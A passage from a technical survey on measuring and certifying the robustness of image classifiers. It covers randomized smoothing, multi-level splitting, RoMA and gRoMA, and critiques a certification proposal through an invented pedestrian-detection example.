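Raising σ increases the largest possible radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, 44 percent were correct, and 12 percent were certified at a radius of 3.

Even these radii are small for the invented road classifier. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an L-infinity change of 4/255 can have an L2 size of 6.1. Covering the entire perturbation set with 100,000 draws would require σ of about 1.6, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would probably hide most pedestrians. With σ = 0.25, the certificate covers L-infinity changes of at most about 0.6/255.

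Certification is also slow. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images this way.

#### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to g, so f could misclassify the unchanged image even if it labels every noisy copy correctly. With σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet image has an L2 norm of about 97, and the certified radius is at most 0.95. The noisy copies therefore lie far outside that radius. The vote uses f's labels on these distant copies to guarantee g's prediction close to the image.

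To use the guarantee, the car would have to run the vote on every camera frame. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies. Their procedure gave no answer for 12 percent of images when it used 100 copies and for 1 percent when it used 10,000. An attacker could make this happen much more often by changing an image by slightly less than the certified radius, because the vote can be almost tied at that distance. The car would need a safe way to respond when its pedestrian detector gives no answer.

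Sutton and colleagues criticise methods of this kind because finding even one error by random sampling can take exponentially many draws. This is a strong objection to using noise to search for weaknesses in f, but it does not undermine the certificate for g, which relies on agreement among the draws rather than on finding an error. The main drawbacks of smoothing are the accuracy lost to noise and the need for repeated runs.

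Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, also object to the amount of computation and to a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. They recommend networks with a built-in limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. One run of such a network gives both a label and a distance within which that label provably cannot change, as with the margin of the two-pixel classifier.

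### Training against noise and training against attacks

If random noise and attacks test different things, training against one may not help with the other. Sutton and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.5 to each pixel value during training. For ships and trucks, test accuracy fell from 95.8 to 85.4 percent, and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images rose from 78 to 84 percent.

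*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on a larger scale, with 229 models and seven datasets. The table shows some of its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under uniform noise with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 (about 8/255).

| Training method | Correct without changes | Correct under AutoAttack | Correct under noise, as a share of initially correct images | Correct both before and under noise, as a share of all images |
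|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% |
| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 86.1% |

The standard network withstood 97.64 percent of random perturbations of the images it had classified correctly, but AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every one of those images. Training with noise improved robustness to random perturbations but not to AutoAttack, while adversarial training improved robustness to both.

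Random noise did reveal some of the standard network's weakest images. About 10 percent of the images the network classified correctly had a failure rate above 1 percent, and about 5 percent had a rate above 10 percent. Any of these images would be very unlikely to go 2,000 draws without a failure, so a failure-free sample of that size is some evidence that an image is not among the most fragile.

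Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. That conclusion depends partly on the denominator. Their random measure excludes images that the network misclassifies before any noise is added, while their AutoAttack figures include them. The last column of the table multiplies the random measure by ordinary accuracy to put both on the same basis. Adversarial training with PGD then ranks last, because it makes many more errors on unchanged images.

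The same difference probably explains a conflict with the results of Mu and Lim, who ranked CVaR above PGD training for random perturbations. On initially correct images in PRBench, CVaR scores lower than PGD training (98.67 against 99.63 percent), but on all images it scores higher (88.7 against 83.5 percent). CVaR's accuracy also depends on the attack, at 33.45 percent under 20 steps of PGD and zero under a 20-step attack based on the work of Carlini and Wagner.

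Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger. At a noise limit of 0.12, about 45 percent of all images stay correctly classified with the standard network, 66 percent with uniform-noise training and 80 percent with PGD training. AT-PR reaches 82 percent. It runs several PGD attacks on each training image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. This takes about five times as long as ordinary PGD training.

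For the invented road classifier, the choice between adversarial training and training only on noise depends on which changes the safety claim covers. Adversarial training lowers ordinary recall, so if the claim covers only weak sensor noise, it could make the car miss more pedestrians. But if the claim covers every change within 4/255, a network trained only on noise could fail on every pedestrian image under some such change and still pass the random test. The PRBench figures are averages over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a developer would have to repeat both measurements on pedestrian images before choosing.

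## Estimating very small failure rates with fewer samples

Plain sampling needs about 3 billion error-free draws to show that one image's failure rate is below one in a billion, but two other methods need far fewer. Multi-level splitting steers the sampling toward errors, while RoMA fits a curve to the classifier's scores and estimates the failure rate from the curve's tail. Both rely on assumptions about parts of the perturbation set that the sample may never have reached, and these assumptions become harder to check as failures become rarer.

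### Multi-level splitting

Some random draws come closer to an error than others. Webb and colleagues measure this with the score

s(x′) = max zᵢ − z_y,

where z_y is the true class's logit and the maximum covers the wrong classes. The classifier makes an error when the score reaches zero. The method climbs toward zero through intermediate levels:

1. Draw N random perturbations and calculate their scores.
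2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other points, and copy the survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the score below the level.
5. Set the next level from the new scores, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The moves turn the copies into roughly independent draws from the region above the current level. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

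P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₍K₋₁₎).

For example, suppose the four-pixel toy image had a pedestrian lead of 0.06055 instead of 0.06. Under uniform noise of up to 4/255, its failure rate would be one in a million. With perfect sampling, the levels would be:

| Level | Pedestrian lead at most | Share of the previous group | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0369 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
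| 2 | 0.0198 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.0102 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.0047 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 (error) | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

A million plain draws would produce only about one error, but at every level here one point in ten succeeds.

If the image has no adversarial example, the levels never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the product falls below a chosen minimum (e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in one experiment) and return zero. A result above zero always comes with actual adversarial examples, but a result of zero does not rule them out.

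#### Cost and accuracy

In most of their experiments, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points and up to 1,000 moves per point. At those settings, each level takes 10 million runs of the network, so six levels take about 60 million. If the moves work perfectly, the standard error is about 7 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling needs about 185 million runs for the same precision, or about three times as many. Splitting's advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 120 million runs and plain sampling about 90 trillion.

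More points reduce random error, and more moves make the copies more independent. Keeping the top tenth at each level worked well, but a larger share could bias estimates for rarer failures. The number of moves mattered more on images than on a small network with six inputs. For an MNIST digit, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many values, needed more moves.

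The six-input network predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established that exactly 172 of its 500 safety properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while 10 billion plain samples found none for eight of them. For the more common violations, the two methods gave closely matching rates.

Webb and colleagues also followed 50 MNIST images while they trained a network to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.1. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

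### How a failure region can go missing

Splitting works well if scores rise steadily toward every failure region. Suppose instead that an image has two failure regions. One covers 10⁻⁹ of the perturbation set, and scores rise gently toward it from all sides. The other covers 10⁻⁷ of the set and lies inside a small zone that covers 10⁻⁵ and is surrounded by low scores. The true failure rate is just over 10⁻⁷.

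About 90 percent of runs with 10,000 starting points would place none in that zone. The survivors would climb toward the other region, and small moves could not take them to the zone because every path there crosses scores below the current level. These runs would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁹, 100 times too low. Repeating the run might not reveal the error, since three runs would all miss the zone 74 percent of the time and give very similar estimates.

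The occasional run that did start in the zone would greatly overestimate the rate, so the average over many runs could still be correct. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, say the tendency to underestimate rare probabilities is well known and attribute it to this kind of lopsided variation.

#### Importance sampling has the same weakness

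Importance sampling draws from a distribution that causes errors more often than the original, and weights each error to correct for the change. Suppose the noise is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and errors occur above 4 and below −4.1. A tester who knows only about the errors above 4 might centre the draws at 4. Practically none would then fall below −4.1, and the estimate would be about 3.2 in 100,000 instead of the correct 5.2. If a draw did fall there, its weight of about 40 billion would make the estimate far too high.

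Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, address this by searching for the most probable point in each failure region. After finding one, they cut away the part of the space it covers and search again. They then spread the draws over all the points they found. The method applies to networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, under Gaussian noise. It provably controls the error, but the search can become enormous. For an MNIST network with only two layers of 20 units, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes the number of these most probable points as "huge".

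The tester can partly check splitting on the 37 pedestrian images for which the attack made the road classifier fail. If splitting returned zero for one of these images, the tester would know that splitting had missed a failure region or that the region was smaller than the chosen minimum.

### Faster versions of splitting

In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) test only whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their method can work with two points. At each step, it discards the point with the lower score, copies the other, and moves the copy about 50 times, keeping its score above the discarded point's. The image passes if no error occurs within a set number of steps.

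With perfect moves, the number of steps before an error follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), where N is the number of points and p is the failure rate. For two points and a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the mean is about 46, and the chance of completing 64 steps without an error is below 1 percent. Completing 64 steps without an error therefore rules out any higher failure rate at 99 percent confidence. This takes about 3,200 runs of the network, whereas plain random sampling would need 46 billion.

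With so few points, the test often rejects good classifiers. An image with a true failure rate of 10⁻¹², 100 times better than required, would fail the test almost nine times in ten. Using 20 points would cut this to about 4 percent but require about 25,600 runs.

The guarantee holds only if the moves produce independent draws from everything above the current level, and an isolated failure region breaks that condition. Two starting points are also much less likely than 10,000 to land near such a region. Using so few samples is therefore safest when the tester has other evidence that no such region exists.

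In 2023, Tit and colleagues added the network's gradients to guide the moves toward higher scores. They tested the method on a linear model with known failure rates. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, it was more accurate than methods without gradients when the budget was small, but the difference disappeared as the budget grew. At 10⁻¹², it remained clearly better. Because a linear model has only one failure region, this comparison could not show whether gradients help find isolated regions. Gradient masking could also make the gradients a poor guide for the moves, as it does for attacks that use gradients.

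### RoMA: reading the rate from a fitted curve

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, use a few hundred to a few thousand plain draws and extrapolate from them. The method has five steps:

1. Draw random perturbations of the image, typically 1,000.
2. For each one, record the highest softmax value among the wrong classes.
3. Use the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, to check whether these values fit a normal distribution.
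4. If they do not, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value v with (v^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln v if λ is zero. Software picks the λ that makes the values look most normal. If they still fail the test, return no answer.
5. Fit a normal curve, and calculate the probability that a value exceeds a chosen threshold.

The threshold is usually 0.6, so RoMA counts only errors that the network makes with at least 60 percent confidence. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. The resulting rate can be much lower than the ordinary failure rate, which includes every wrong label.

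#### The published example

In their worked example, 10,000 perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image gave wrong-class values with a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The distance from the mean to the threshold is

z = (0.6 − 0.499) / 0.059 = 1.712 standard deviations.

A normal distribution has 95.65 percent of its values below that point, so the failure rate is about 4.3 percent. Levy and Katz print 1.741 for the point and 95.91 percent for the share below it, which gives a failure rate of 4.1 percent. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the most favourable unrounded inputs would give only 1.735. The discrepancy is small, but it is in the paper's main illustration.

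The mean matters more. If a wrong class has more than 50 percent confidence, the classifier always predicts it, and on the fitted curve this happens for about 49 percent of the perturbations. The classifier therefore mislabels at least about half of the perturbed images, yet RoMA gives a robustness score of about 96 percent.

The example also doesn't need extrapolation. At a rate of 4.3 percent, about 430 of the 10,000 draws would cross the threshold, and counting them would give the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points without assuming any curve.

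#### What the normality test can establish

Levy and Katz state that the Anderson–Darling test guarantees the soundness of the scores. In their experiments, RoMA relied heavily on transformation. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gave normally distributed values before transformation. After it, RoMA returned an answer for about 90 percent of images in one experiment and 82 percent of queries in another.

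They suggest that drawing more samples or evaluating other images can sometimes make up for a missing answer. Replacing images could bias a class score, so the tester should report missing answers for each class, as with verifier time-outs.

Passing the test shows only that the sample gave no strong evidence against a normal distribution. A sample of 1,000 usually reaches about three standard deviations above the mean, while a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six. Beyond the range of the sample, the estimate depends entirely on the fitted curve.

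Suppose an image's wrong-class values are normal with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, except that 1 perturbation in 100,000 lands in a small region where the value is 0.95. A sample of 1,000 would miss that region 99 percent of the time. RoMA would then estimate a failure rate of about 10⁻²³, because the threshold of 0.6 is ten standard deviations above the mean, while the true rate is 10⁻⁵.

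The fitted curve can also overestimate the failure rate. The original four-pixel toy image has an exact failure rate of 1 in 409,000. Its wrong-class values are nearly normally distributed, so a sample of 1,000 could easily pass the test. With a threshold of 0.5, the fitted curve would give a failure rate of about 1 in 2,200, which is 190 times too high. The true distribution has a hard limit because each pixel can shift by at most 4/255, whereas a normal curve has no limit.

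Even if the values were normally distributed, a sample of 1,000 would leave considerable uncertainty about the mean and standard deviation. An estimated rate of 1 in a billion would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 5 in a billion. RoMA's single number does not include this uncertainty.

#### Comparison with exact counts

The best reply to these objections is that the method has matched exact answers. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into regions and calculates precisely what share of it causes failures. Exact Count finished on six small artificial networks:

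| Exact failure rate | RoMA's failure rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | −0.96 |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | −0.12 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | +0.15 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | −1.00 |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | −0.26 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | +0.06 |

The agreement is close, but failures are common in all six networks. Counting errors in 10,000 plain draws would usually also come within one point. The comparison therefore cannot show that RoMA extrapolates correctly to unobserved failure rates.

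Levy and colleagues also ran both methods on five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Exact Count timed out after 24 hours on all five, so the accuracy of RoMA's estimated failure rates, 0.8 to 2.8 percent, is unknown. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes certifying products with RoMA, describes the validation in a way that suggests it covered these networks.

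An error of one percentage point is 10 million times a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹. A method with that error could not distinguish a classifier that fails once in a billion draws from one that fails once in a hundred.

A second comparison used typing errors in film reviews. The scores failed the normality test even after transformation, but the robustness estimates for two language models (94.44 and 93.94 percent) were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures. This suggests that the accuracy came from ordinary sampling at a fairly high failure rate, not from the normal curve. A fairer test would use networks with known failure rates of one in a million or less, such as the linear models that Tit and colleagues used.

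RoMA may still be useful for ranking images or classes when failures are common enough to check by counting. Levy and Katz found an average failure rate of 2.89 percent for cats and 0.61 percent for trucks, again counting only confident errors. The standard deviations within these classes, 8.8 and 4.3 points, are larger than the gap between the averages, although Levy and Katz describe them as very small. With roughly 900 or more images in each class, the averages almost certainly differ, but many cat images are as robust as many truck images. The average rates for cats, dogs and birds are within 0.13 points of one another, too close to rank.

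### gRoMA's class scores

*gRoMA* extends the method to whole classes. It runs RoMA on a sample of images from one class, skips those the network misclassifies, and averages the remaining scores. In a test of a CIFAR-10 network with 100 images per class, airplane scored highest, at 99.91 percent, and cat and ship scored lowest, at 99.52 percent.

The gap is only 0.39 percentage points, which is too small to support the ranking given the paper's stated tolerance of 5 points. The airplane score also comes from an unusually narrow sample. Because the researchers were interested in aviation, they used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200, and they expected that class to do well. The result may reflect that one aircraft type more than airplanes in general.

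The scores are not directly comparable with RoMA's either, because the threshold is 0.07 instead of 0.6 and the formal definition concerns how much the network's confidence in one class changes, whether or not the predicted label changes.

#### The error bound

*gRoMA* uses Hoeffding's inequality for the error bound. For n independent scores that always lie between a and b, the chance that their average is off by at least t is at most

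2 exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²).

Robustness scores range from 0 to 1. With 100 images per class and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula gives an upper bound of 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21, on the probability that the estimate is off by more than the tolerance. This bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Lowering it to 5 percent would take 738 images per class, or a tolerance of 0.136 with 100 images.

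The researchers instead set the range to five standard deviations of the scores on each side of the average. The chance that the ship score is off by more than 5 points is then less than 0.16 percent. For airplane and four other classes, it is less than 0.0005 percent.

That step is invalid because Hoeffding's inequality requires bounds that contain every possible score, and a standard deviation calculated from the sample does not provide them. Suppose 5.1 percent of a class's images failed under every perturbation and the rest never failed. The true score would be 94.9 percent, but a random sample of 100 images would include none of the failing images about 0.5 percent of the time. The measured score would then be 100 percent, with a standard deviation of zero. The chance of an error above 5 points is therefore at least 0.5 percent, about 1,000 times the figure given for the airplane class.

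The researchers justify the range by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. The ship figure implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A normal distribution with that standard deviation and an average of 99.52 percent would give about 43 percent of images scores above 100 percent, which is impossible.

This standard deviation also gives a rough check on whether the ranking is real. The ship average has a standard error of about 0.26 points, so the gap between ship and airplane is at most about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Even a valid bound could not separate these classes with 100 images each, because the zero-failure calculation allows an average failure rate of up to 2.95 percent after 100 perfect scores.

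### When nobody knows the distribution

Splitting, RoMA and *gRoMA* all need a stated distribution of perturbations. Recent work often keeps this requirement. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower limit on the probability of a correct label under Gaussian noise, and train networks to raise it. Their formula simplifies to

failure rate ≤ average loss under the noise / smallest loss that any error can have.

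When a classifier makes an error, the true class's softmax value is at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With this minimum, proving a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ requires an average loss below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A sample could easily miss the few large losses that determine such an average, so the formula is more useful for training than for measuring very small failure rates.

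*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a known distribution and defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the lowest probability of a correct label across a chosen set of distributions. This value can't be higher than the result for any single distribution in the set, or lower than the worst-case result an ideal attack would give.

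The measure's meaning depends largely on the set of distributions chosen. If this set includes every distribution inside the perturbation set, the measure is zero whenever an adversarial example exists, because one of the distributions puts all its probability on that example. The measure's class average is then the same as robust recall.

To search for a bad distribution, Wang and colleagues train a small network to control a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. It generates low-resolution noise, which they enlarge to the size of the image and keep within epsilon. They then draw samples from the learned distribution to estimate how often the classifier is right. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the shares of initially correct images that stay correct are:

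| Perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned noise, the same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned noise that depends on the class | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned noise that depends on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned noise that depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack with ten steps | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

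The network looks much safer under uniform noise than under learned noise. This is probably partly because enlarged low-resolution noise changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects cancel less than those of independent pixel noise. A tester who assumed uniform noise at 16/255 would expect fewer than 3 percent of perturbations to cause errors, but one of the learned distributions causes errors 35 percent of the time.

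The learned figures are not safe lower limits. Noise that can depend on both the class and the image should do at least as much damage as noise that depends only on the class, because the first kind includes the second. But at 16/255, accuracy is 76.27 percent with noise that can depend on both and 64.88 percent with class-only noise, so the search must have missed more damaging distributions. This table contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the estimate.

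The estimate also depends on the tools used for the search. Raising the number of Gaussian components from 3 to 12 lowered one result from 78.59 to 73.11 percent. Replacing the network that extracts image features for the search raised another from 76.27 to 86.41 percent, even though the classifier under test did not change.

For the invented road classifier, the tester could limit the set to distributions that match the camera, such as sensor noise whose strength and correlation between pixels vary within measured limits. The tester could then search separately for the distribution that causes the most errors on pedestrians, since the one that causes the most errors across all four classes may be a different one.

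## Writing and judging a claim for a safety-critical system

A test result supports a claim about particular images, a particular set of changes to them and one version of the classifier. Writers can easily drop these limits when they shorten the claim.

The table gives examples for the invented road classifier at an L-infinity epsilon of 4/255. The pedestrian counts come from the earlier verification example: 37 confirmed adversarial examples, 48 completed proofs and 15 time-outs. Suppose also that a curve fitted to 1,000 scores from one image gave a failure rate of one in a billion.

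| Evidence | A sentence it permits | A tempting sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed example | The classifier is not locally robust at 4/255 on 37 of these 100 pedestrian images. | The car will miss 37 percent of pedestrians. |
| Failed attack | This attack, with these settings, found no adversarial example within 4/255 of any of the 100 empty-road images. | The empty-road class is robust at 4/255. |
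| Failure-free sample | On this pedestrian image, chosen before the test, at most 0.15 percent of uniform perturbations at 4/255 cause an error, at 95 percent confidence. | No change of up to 4/255 causes an error on this image. |
| Fitted tail | If the scores follow the fitted curve far beyond the sampled values, this image's failure rate is about one in a billion. | Testing has shown that the failure rate is below one in a billion. |
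| Completed proof | If the verifier is sound, no change of up to 4/255 alters this network's label for these 48 pedestrian images. | The classifier is safe for 48 percent of pedestrians. |
| Time-out | The verifier did not settle 15 of the pedestrian images within its time limit. | The verifier found nothing wrong with 63 pedestrian images. |

A tester can combine rows that concern the same images. For the 100 pedestrian images, this gives a range of 48 to 63 percent for robust recall. If the images are a random sample, the binomial method used earlier widens the range to about 39 to 71 percent for all correctly classified pedestrian images. Each end of the wider range holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

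### What to report for each class

Readers can check such sentences only if the report gives the following for each class:

- The number of inputs drawn, how the tester chose them, how many separate scenes they came from, and every exclusion with its reason, with a separate count of initial errors.
- The norm and the full epsilon grid, including the values with the worst results.
- The distribution of the random perturbations, and how the software handled pixel values outside the legal range.
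- The attacks, with their losses, step sizes, restarts and target classes, and the share of planted examples they found.
- The sampling budget, and the time, memory and hardware allowed for each verification query.
- Time-outs and missing answers, counted separately from passes and failures.
- Every bound, with its confidence level and the number of other bounds that must hold at the same time.
- The versions of the classifier, the code that prepares its images, and the attack and verification software.

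Software versions matter because certifiers have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found three in one certifier. The first made it underestimate a network's sensitivity. The second made it certify any input whose class scores were all equal, at any epsilon, although the slightest change could alter the label. Someone who knows a network's weights can search for such inputs, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on three image datasets. The third came from rounding, which made the certifier calculate a sensitivity of zero for networks with very small weights.

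The replacement program calculates with exact fractions, and a proof checker confirmed that its code meets a formal definition of robustness. Some rounding issues remain outside the verified part. Readers of a report can't tell from "certified robust" alone which of these programs produced the result.

### When to test again

The classifier needs a new test when its weights change, or when a change to image preparation, batch size or hardware could alter a label. The tester can start with the old adversarial examples, which are quick to check. If one still causes an error, the new version is not locally robust at that image either. If none does, the tester still has to run the attack again, because the new version may have different weaknesses.

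Some findings require a new test even when the classifier stays the same:

- An adversarial example for an image that a verifier had proved robust puts every proof from that version of the verifier in doubt.
- If a new attack breaks images that the old one could not, the tester should run it on every class. Otherwise the class profile will compare results from attacks of different strengths.
- If the car misreads a pedestrian because of a disturbance outside the perturbation set, the original claim may still be true, but it covers the wrong changes. The tester then has to revise the claim before testing again.

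If developers retrain the network on the 37 broken pedestrian images, the next test needs new images. A second test on the same 37 would partly measure how well the network had learned them.

Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change in operating conditions. They also describe a loop in which developers retrain a failed model and apply again. With repeated attempts, the tester should divide the permitted error among the planned attempts, as with bounds for several classes.

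### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Even a carefully worded failure rate doesn't tell anyone whether the rate is acceptable. Levy and Perl argue in their April 2026 proposal that the main regulatory frameworks don't settle this either, because they require safety without giving a number or a way to check it. They propose two stages:

1. A public authority fixes the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the perturbation domain that the system must withstand.
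2. A statistical test, using the curve-fitting methods RoMA and gRoMA, calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than δ.

Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. A speed limit doesn't make driving safe for everyone, but society accepts the remaining accidents in return for mobility. Engineers can't derive such a number from the system, so they say the authority should choose it publicly before the test. The test doesn't need the network's weights, so an outside body could repeat it.

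Fixing the limit first is sound and doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could set the same two parameters and accept either a failure-free sample or a completed proof as evidence.

Levy and Perl's fallback for difficult data weakens the first stage, however. If the scores don't fit a normal curve even after transformation, the developer may narrow the perturbation domain until they do. Levy and Perl require the certificate to flag the parts left out, but those parts could contain the kind of glare that causes the most errors, and the developer would be choosing the domain after seeing results. The authority should have to approve any narrowing as a new claim.

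#### The emergency-braking illustration

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a camera system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They borrow a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour from aviation and divide it among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise from an ageing sensor. Their formula is

P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ.

Here εᵢ is one kind of disturbance, and its exposure weight ωᵢ is an estimate of how often the car meets it. Thermal noise is always present, so its weight is 1. They give no numbers for the other two, so the weights below are invented:

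| Disturbance | Exposure weight | Highest failure rate while present, per hour | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ |

Glare is allowed to cause failures at 20 times the rate of thermal noise because it is present for only a twentieth of the time. This lets developers concentrate on the most common conditions, but it makes the certificate depend on how often each condition is assumed to occur. If a driver in a northern winter met glare 20 percent of the time instead of 5, and the classifier stayed the same, the total would rise to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, more than twice the limit.

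The sum also leaves out combinations. A scratched lens scatters low sunlight, and the two together may cause errors that neither causes alone. A tester would have to add such combinations as separate rows.

In the second stage, the developer would draw correctly classified pedestrian images, apply random disturbances to them, and use gRoMA to bound the failure rate. Levy and Perl outline this test but did not run it. Their illustration includes no actual braking system, network, images or measured failure rate. They call it a proof of concept and leave testing on a real deployed system to future work. Their conclusion nevertheless says that the framework, "applied to" an emergency-braking system, produces a concrete certificate.

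#### From one perturbation to one hour

The limit in the illustration is a rate per operating hour, but RoMA estimates the probability that one random perturbation of one image causes an error. Levy and Perl compare the two numbers directly. Converting one to the other requires facts about the car and its surroundings that the illustration doesn't include.

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and has a pedestrian in view for 36 seconds of each hour, or 1,080 frames. If a single wrong frame counted as a failure, the failure rate per frame would have to be below about 9 × 10⁻¹³ to meet the hourly limit of 10⁻⁹, which is about 1,000 times stricter than allowing 10⁻⁹ per frame.

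But a single wrong frame may do no harm. Suppose the car meets ten pedestrians an hour for 3.6 seconds each, gets 1 percent of frames wrong, and fails to brake only after ten wrong frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the car will fail about 10⁻¹⁷ times an hour. If glare instead spoils every frame in 1 percent of encounters and none in the rest, the car will fail about once every ten hours. The same error rate per frame can therefore put the car's hourly failure rate far below or far above the limit.

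The second case probably fits glare and scratches better, since they last much longer than a frame. Setting the limit per encounter with a pedestrian and testing on video sequences would be better. The aviation figure also applies to a whole function, such as flight control. A car may have radar that detects a pedestrian the camera misses, so the limit for the classifier alone could reasonably be looser.

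The certificate would also say nothing about pedestrians that the classifier misses without any disturbance, because gRoMA skips those images.

Finally, the proposed test is impractical at this limit because Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use for the bound, requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, and in gRoMA each sample is a separate image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that using the inequality may cause the test to reject systems that are safe enough. They also warn that the test could certify an unsafe system if random sampling misses a narrow region of errors.

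### Attackers, and certificates for the wrong property

Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attackers. RoMA follows the aviation practice of treating failures as random events, so its certificate describes reliability in the absence of attacks. That is reasonable for thermal noise, but it gives no assurance against someone who shines a projector at the road. An authority that cares about both random failures and attacks would need a separate limit for attacks.

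A completed proof covers attackers only if they stay within the perturbation set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people read too much into such certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change. It doesn't show that the label is right, or that nobody has already altered the image. If an attacker has altered an image of a pedestrian so that the classifier labels it as empty road, that wrong label can also have a certificate.

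This objection is strongest for certificates that a car calculates while driving, when nobody knows the true label. It is much weaker for a test on labelled images, where the tester can require the predicted label to be correct as well as stable.

A certificate can also be much weaker than it sounds when converted to another norm. For example, the L2 radii from randomized smoothing cover only tiny L-infinity changes.

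Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend giving access only to trusted people. Publishing robust recall for each class would probably reveal little, but publishing the certified distance for every image would reveal more.

They accept that even a partial guarantee improves security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other protections and turn certification into "security theatre". They call for research on how users understand these claims. Until then, it is safest to state the norm, the radius and the need for a correct label in the same sentence as the word "certified".

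#### A check that could not fail

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) gives an example from brain–computer interfaces. The classifiers use electrical signals from the scalp to work out which of four movements a person is imagining. For each of nine people, Bindra trained a small network called EEGNet on one recording session and tested it on another.

Bindra calculated an upper limit L on how fast the network's outputs could change, then checked whether a change of size ε moved the outputs by at most Lε. EEGNet passed this check at every tested size. A PGD attack with 40 steps and two restarts gave these average accuracies, where guessing would give 25 percent:

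| Size of the change | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
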